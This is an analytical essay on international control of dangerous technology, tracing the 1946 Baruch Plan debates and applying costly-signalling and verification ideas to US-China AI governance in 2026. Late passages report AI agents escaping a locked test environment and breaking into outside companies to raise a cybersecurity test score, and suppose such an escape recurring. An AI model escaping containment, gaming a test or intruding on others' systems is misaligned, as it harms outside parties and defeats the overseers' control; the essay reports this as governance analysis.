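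Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant needed to make a bomb. Countries could do safer work, such as operating small research reactors, under license. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules whatever the reason, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." Peaceful and military uranium mining look the same, but it is easy to tell whether a mine belongs to the Authority.

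The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. The consultants estimated that a country that seized them would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give its neighbors that long to respond.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' ideas but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson and Lilienthal had argued against this addition. The United States had itself insisted on the veto when the UN was founded, because Congress would not have let other countries send American troops to war.

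Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal, which the UN catalogues as a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) based on atomic energy. The two governments wanted to do things in nearly opposite order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | All states agree not to make or use atomic bombs |
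| Next | It takes over dangerous plants in agreed stages | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has, once controls work | Governments work out a system of control |
| Punishment | By the Security Council, with no veto | By each state at home and by the Security Council, with the veto |

Gromyko at first stressed that nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to a July newspaper report (Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*). By the end of the month he was saying that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that no inspection could guarantee peace (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*).

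Each side was asking the other to give up its main protection first. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy and a large army, while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb. Baruch never said at what stage the United States would disarm. The consultants had written that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This passage, which Atomic Archive reproduces, was meant to reassure Americans but could only worry Moscow. In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

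On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption. The US Energy Department's history *International control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Fears that a different design could have met

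The quarrel over the veto was probably avoidable. If the Soviet Union had seized the Authority's plants, probably only war would have stopped it, and its opponents could have fought in self-defense without the Council's permission. The consultants' version had no punishment clause. It relied on openness and cooperation to warn everyone of a violation, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the plan. Baruch's clause therefore added little protection but gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse.

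A compromise was also possible. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency make some of its decisions by majority vote. An agreement could have let a majority order inspections while keeping the veto over punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, works roughly this way. A majority of its board can report a country to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

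A timetable might have eased the fear that the United States would never disarm. The country could have stopped making bombs when the Authority opened, and handed over a share of its bomb material each time the Authority completed a stage. The serious drawback for Washington was that an accurate schedule would have revealed how few bombs it had, about nine in mid-1946, while the Soviet army was still in Central Europe.

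Soviet secrecy was harder to accommodate. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway, uses Stalin's papers to show that Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies on 9 November 1946. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared sites and offered little for dealing with hidden ones. Foreigners traveling freely could have seen how badly the war had damaged the country.

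No design could have removed the American lead in knowledge without defeating the plan's purpose. If the agreement had collapsed after every bomb was gone, the United States could have rebuilt its arsenal much sooner than the Soviet Union could have built one. Letting Soviet scientists catch up beforehand would have closed this gap, but it would also have created the second nuclear power that the plan was meant to prevent.

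In August 1945, Stalin had also started a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. A greedy state would behave this way, but so would a security seeker with very little trust. A better American offer would probably still have failed in 1946, but it would have revealed more about Soviet motives because Moscow would have had fewer good reasons to refuse.

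### Shared control from the start

Common security implies that rivals should run such a project together from the beginning, preferably before any of them has a lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The review also mentions a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and applies it to AI.

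The ITER fusion reactor in France shows that rivals can share an advanced technology. It grew out of a proposal Gorbachev made to Reagan in 1985, and its members now include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. Each supplies parts of the machine, and all share the resulting knowledge. Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But ITER is an easy case, because nobody had a working fusion power plant when the project began and a member that left could not use the reactor to threaten the others.

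Members of a protective project would also have to agree on a voting rule. Suppose five great powers share control, and each has an independent 90% chance of approving an emergency action that is needed. If all five must agree, the project acts only 59% of the time. If four are enough, it acts 92% of the time, but then four members can act against the fifth. The project could require unanimity only for force against a member and let a majority decide everything else, as in the compromise that was possible in 1947.

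Joint control does not by itself separate protective from offensive uses. In a shared laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to develop vaccines, scientists from rival countries could watch one another's experiments, which would make it hard to build a weapon there. But they would all learn which changes make a virus spread more easily, and they could take that knowledge home.

A shared AI laboratory would be even harder to protect. A country that seized one of the Authority's uranium plants would still have needed about a year to become a serious threat. But a trained AI model is a computer file, and a member that copied it could run the copy as soon as it had enough chips. Members could reduce this danger by splitting the file among several countries, so that none could run the model alone.

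Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested another form of divided control in January 2025. Large AI computers would need weekly authorization from three international bodies, and nobody could authorize one computer without authorizing all of them. A member therefore could not use the system to shut down only its rivals. But a shutdown would stop medical research as well as weapons design, because the chips cannot distinguish between uses.

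### Protective technology only

Applying non-offensive defense would mean restricting the project to technology that protects people without threatening anyone. Bostrom's version, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Buterin has promoted a similar program since 2023 called "d/acc", where *d* stands mainly for defensive and decentralized, and *acc* for acceleration. He wants better defenses against disease, cyberattack and disinformation, and he wants them to work without a central authority that someone could capture.

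This avoids many of the fears described above. A country can filter the air in its schools without admitting inspectors or accepting anyone's orders, and it can stop whenever it likes.

Some biological tools are easy to recognize as protective, such as air filters, which cannot infect anyone. Bostrom includes better monitoring of disease outbreaks among the technologies worth speeding up. He is more cautious about machines that make DNA, because they help both vaccine developers and people who want to build a virus. He suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, rather than anyone being allowed to buy a machine.

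Even a vaccine can frighten a rival if only one side has it. An army that is immune to a disease can spread it more safely, just as a country with a missile shield might be more willing to strike first. Sharing the vaccine removes this advantage. In terms of Boserup's condition, it strengthens both sides' defenses without adding to either side's offense. Sharing is also a good costly signal, because a government that planned to use the disease as a weapon would give up that weapon, while one with no such plan would lose only the price of the doses.

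AI that searches software for security flaws is harder to classify. A company can use the list of flaws to repair them and a spy agency can use the same list to break in, so the effect depends on who gets it first. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and for years used it for spying without telling the company. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 North Korean hackers used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. A protective project could promise to report every flaw to the software's makers, but a rival could not easily check that it was holding none back. The project would be less threatening if it used AI to write software with mathematical proofs that certain attacks cannot work, and gave that software to everyone.

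The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more ambitious proposal in recent essays. He argues that AI could speed up design and production so much that rivals could deploy defenses together on a huge scale, openly enough for each to see what the other was building. If this works, both could quickly become much safer. But factories that can make defenses quickly could probably make weapons quickly too. In the 1980s, supporters of non-offensive defense could argue that rebuilding an invasion force would take years and give plenty of warning. Faster production would shorten that warning unless inspectors could see what the factories were making.

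A project of this kind also leaves some dangers unaddressed. Bostrom thinks differential development can gain time but cannot by itself solve a problem where attack remains much easier than protection. Nuclear weapons may be such a case.

### Inspection that protects secrets

Where protective technology isn't enough, members have to check what others are doing. Diplomats spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of its biodefense program and drug companies.

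Inspections may not have to expose so much. In 2014 the physicist Alexander Glaser and two colleagues published a way to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it is built. An inspector passes neutrons through the warhead and counts how many reach each detector. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 counts at one detector and 700 at another. The host secretly starts those detectors at 700 and 300, so that both end at 1,000. The inspector sees only that the totals match and learns nothing about the design. A fake that added 400 counts at the first detector would bring the total there to 1,100.

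The host might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspector tests the warhead alongside one known to be real and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which. A cheating host has an even chance of being caught in each test, and a one-in-32 chance of passing five tests undetected.

Biologists have a similar tool. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but customers want to keep their research private, and a published list of dangerous sequences would help anyone planning an attack. SecureDNA, a screening system that American, Chinese and European researchers helped develop, uses encryption to compare the order with the list without revealing either to the other side. It can flag a piece of a known virus, but it cannot tell whether the customer wants it for a vaccine or a weapon, so someone still has to ask.

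The most detailed AI treaty proposals return to the idea of 1946. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the scale of AI training and checking compliance by tracking the specialized chips it needs. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. A limit on scale partly avoids this problem, because a training run over the limit breaks the rules whatever its purpose.

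Chips are in some ways a good substitute for uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centers use a lot of electricity. But better methods may let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, and the limit would then have to fall until it restricted much ordinary computing. The consultants of 1946 had a similar problem. They hoped to treat nuclear fuel so that it would be hard to use in a bomb, but this has never worked as they expected. Prospectors also later found uranium where nobody had thought to look.

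Inspectors could check a declared data center without reading its secrets. The owner would record what the chips did in a sealed log, and inspectors would pick short segments at random and rerun them on a secure computer that reports only whether the results match. If 1% of the segments were false, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. These checks would confirm how much computing went into a model and whether that computing followed the agreed rules, but not what the owner planned to do with the model.

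In a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some use security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine these methods well enough to be confident in them, but many of the devices still need to be built or thoroughly tested. A rival would want to take the devices apart, since a device that monitors a computer could be used to spy on it or switch it off. If both sides design and build the devices together, each has less reason to suspect the other of hiding something in them.

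None of this helps with undeclared data centers. To find them, inspectors would need satellite pictures, electricity and sales records, and the right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. The UN commission's experts expected the search for hidden plants to cause the sharpest conflict with national sovereignty. The project could let a country move unrelated equipment out of sight before a visit, or send inspectors from neutral states. But a government with a secret military site in the same building may still refuse, and other members would not know whether it was hiding a violation or something the agreement allows.

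## Can restraint in AI development reassure rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies, say they want advanced AI to benefit everyone. But Chinese officials also see them as trying to stay ahead of China, and they are based in a country that restricts China's access to advanced chips. In 2026 both companies limited some of their own work and called on Washington to prepare for a slower pace of AI development. These steps can reassure Beijing only if a company or government seeking dominance would not have taken them.

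### From pledges to guarantees

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the theory of costly signals to AI in a 2023 report, *Decoding Intentions*. They advised policymakers to make pledges they could not break without political, reputational or financial harm, according to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. One of their examples was Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until after a competitor released a similar product. The delay lost Anthropic an early start with customers but did not prevent a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023.

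In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries if AI were about to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a foreign government that believed it was might fear for its country's survival and attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

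Most costly signals work badly here because an aggressive government gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a government that would never use its advantage to dominate others, and 100 to one that would. The restrained government might sacrifice up to 10 to reassure its rivals, but the aggressive one would gladly make the same sacrifice. In Kydd's model, a concession could distinguish the two types because both expected the same reward. Patell and Guest conclude that when dominance is within reach, a sacrifice cannot distinguish them if the government bears it regardless of what it does later.

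Public vows may not bind a country that becomes dominant, because its voters may not mind if their leaders break a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power left to punish it. The experiments that Yoder cites found that voters punish leaders little or not at all for breaking an assurance, but Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that such penalties can make assurances credible. Leaders also change, and gaining enormous power may change the aims of those who stay.

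Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit, which the United States would lose if it used its advantage against other countries and recover if it did not. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance. If AI makes the country much richer, a sum that looks enormous today might later be too small to deter it.

The most reassuring measure would be to make domination impossible. American developers could build AI that lacks the abilities a conqueror would need, or that refuses to use them even when its operator asks. Nobody can currently guarantee either. An AI with general scientific ability could help design weapons, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks these limits.

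More modestly, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. A determined government could get around this, so it would be only a weak signal.

But a weak signal may be enough if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is coming. Suppose domination would be five times as bad for a rival as a preventive war, and that the war would certainly prevent it. The rival should then attack only if it sees more than a 20% chance of domination. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it will hold off only if it sees at most a 20% chance that Washington would use it. But suppose it sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that Washington would then use it. The overall risk is about 22%, and a signal that lowers only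 the last figure to 50% brings the risk down to 18%, below the threshold for attack.

### What the companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The promise could reassure regulators, customers and competitors, but it bound the company only as long as the company kept it. A careful company that expects its competitors to keep going has the same reason to drop such a promise as a greedy one, so the decision does not prove that Anthropic had become greedy. It does suggest that the company expected the penalty for dropping the promise to be bearable.

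The next appeal for restraint came on 28 July, when staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to this work, in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

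The letter was public, but OpenAI's staff risked little by signing it once their employer supported the idea. A company that wanted to dominate the industry could also support the idea, since the tools might never be used and a general slowdown could preserve its lead. The letter is more useful as preparation than as a signal, because governments that wanted to slow down later would first need a way to check compliance.

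On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new abilities.

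Pausing training is a sacrifice for a company in a close race. But OpenAI was dealing with a danger to itself, and a company that cared only about its own interests would also want to keep its models contained. Outsiders relied largely on OpenAI's own account of what had stopped. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI will stop when its containment fails, but much weaker evidence that it would give up an advantage to make someone else feel safer.

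Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed proposals. In September he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

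Amodei was mainly addressing Congress, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A greedy market leader might propose the same law, because strict rules burden smaller competitors and a waiting period protects whoever is ahead. Anthropic has also acted without waiting for a law, which Amodei says demonstrates its belief in these principles. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company already applies a 14-day waiting period to itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for everyone.

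The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, which is probably its most convincing step. A company with something to hide has more to lose by letting outsiders in. The evaluators can also check some of the company's other claims, though Beijing would still have to trust the evaluators.

### Competitors at home and rivals abroad

A government can make all the companies in its country slow down, which gives them a way out of their prisoners' dilemma that states lack. Until that happens, Amodei relies partly on competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that are easy to copy, but a long pause would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits.

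The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

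Even a strict American law might not address Beijing's main worry. Rules against accidents would protect China too, since an escaped model can cross borders. But an AI that reliably does what its operators want is also more useful to the US government. A Chinese official could believe that Amodei is sincere about safety and still worry about how Washington would use a safe and very powerful system.

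Chinese observers may not separate American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. These military writers consistently linked the company's abilities to American national power.

### How China reads American proposals

Amodei's September essay got a similar response. He had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were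 White House policy.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, interviewed three researchers about the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research in Shenzhen on AI for robots, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

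State media choose their experts, so the interviews are better evidence of what Beijing wanted to say than of what its officials believe. Xiang still has a point, because Amodei's plan resembles the hedging described earlier, which works only if the rival sees it as a precaution. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

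The United States and China have made some progress. Their negotiators discussed AI shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. The presidents agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to report.

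In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two countries have not committed to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even a greedy state could make these promises, since its leaders would want to keep control of their own weapons anyway and other countries would struggle to check whether it kept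 its word.

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Each position suits its country, because common rules usually appeal more to the side that is behind.

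### Slowing down from ahead and from behind

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne. A gap like this helps explain why the two governments might see the same proposal differently. The table below uses illustrative starting computing capacities of 100 for the United States and 10 for China.

| Proposed rule | United States | China | Who would gain from it |
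|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop expanding | Stays at 100 | Stays at 10 | The leader, which keeps its whole advantage |
| Both cut by half | Falls to 50 | Falls to 5 | The leader, which still has ten times as much |
| Neither may exceed 20 | Falls to 20 | May grow to 20 | The follower, which can catch up |

A greedy leader would happily propose a freeze, and a greedy follower would happily propose a low common ceiling. An offer that favors the rival is better evidence of a country's intentions, such as an American proposal for a low common ceiling or Chinese acceptance of a freeze. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a freeze, because the leader would stay ahead if both countries observed it.

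A pause by the leader alone could reassure rivals because it would give up some of the lead that a company seeking dominance would want to keep. If American companies were six months ahead and stopped for two, their lead would shrink to four months. A follower that paused alone would fall further behind, but this would do less to reassure the leader, because the leader had less to fear from it. The follower might do better to open its data centers to inspectors, especially if the leader's main worry is a secret project.

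Washington could also offer to relax its chip controls, but the offer may reassure Beijing less than it once would have. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States still lets them buy, as China tries to develop its own. If Beijing fears another cutoff, it has good reason not to depend on American chips even when it can get them.

### Does restraint only help the less careful?

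If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may build the most powerful systems. Leavy (2026) makes this objection about countries in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei opposes a general pause for a similar reason, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

The objection is strong against a long pause that continues whatever others do, but much weaker against measures that mostly protect the developer who takes them. OpenAI had reason to stop and repair its containment even if every competitor kept working, because its own model was the danger. McManus and her coauthors call this high payoff independence.

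When the value of restraint does depend on others, developers can make their own restraint conditional on that of others. Suppose two countries agree to pause for six months, and each may resume as soon as inspectors catch the other cheating. If inspectors need one month to notice, an honest country loses one month of progress instead of six. An honest leader that was six months ahead would still be five months ahead. An honest follower has no lead to absorb the loss, so going first is less risky for the leader.

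This calculation assumes that progress is steady. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a month of secret work could yield far more progress than it does now, and inspectors would have to catch cheating sooner. The tools for verifying compliance are not ready for a pause on which a country's survival might depend. Conditional promises can also produce a deadlock in which each side waits for the other to act. GRIT's announced first steps address this problem.

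The incident channel offers a small first step of this kind. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it. Using it to report an embarrassing failure at home would be a greater sacrifice, and a government that wanted to hide what its AI could do would be reluctant to make it. Suppose American AI agents escape again and break into a Chinese company's computers. If Washington reported the breach before the Chinese discovered it, Beijing could compare the report with the evidence on those computers.
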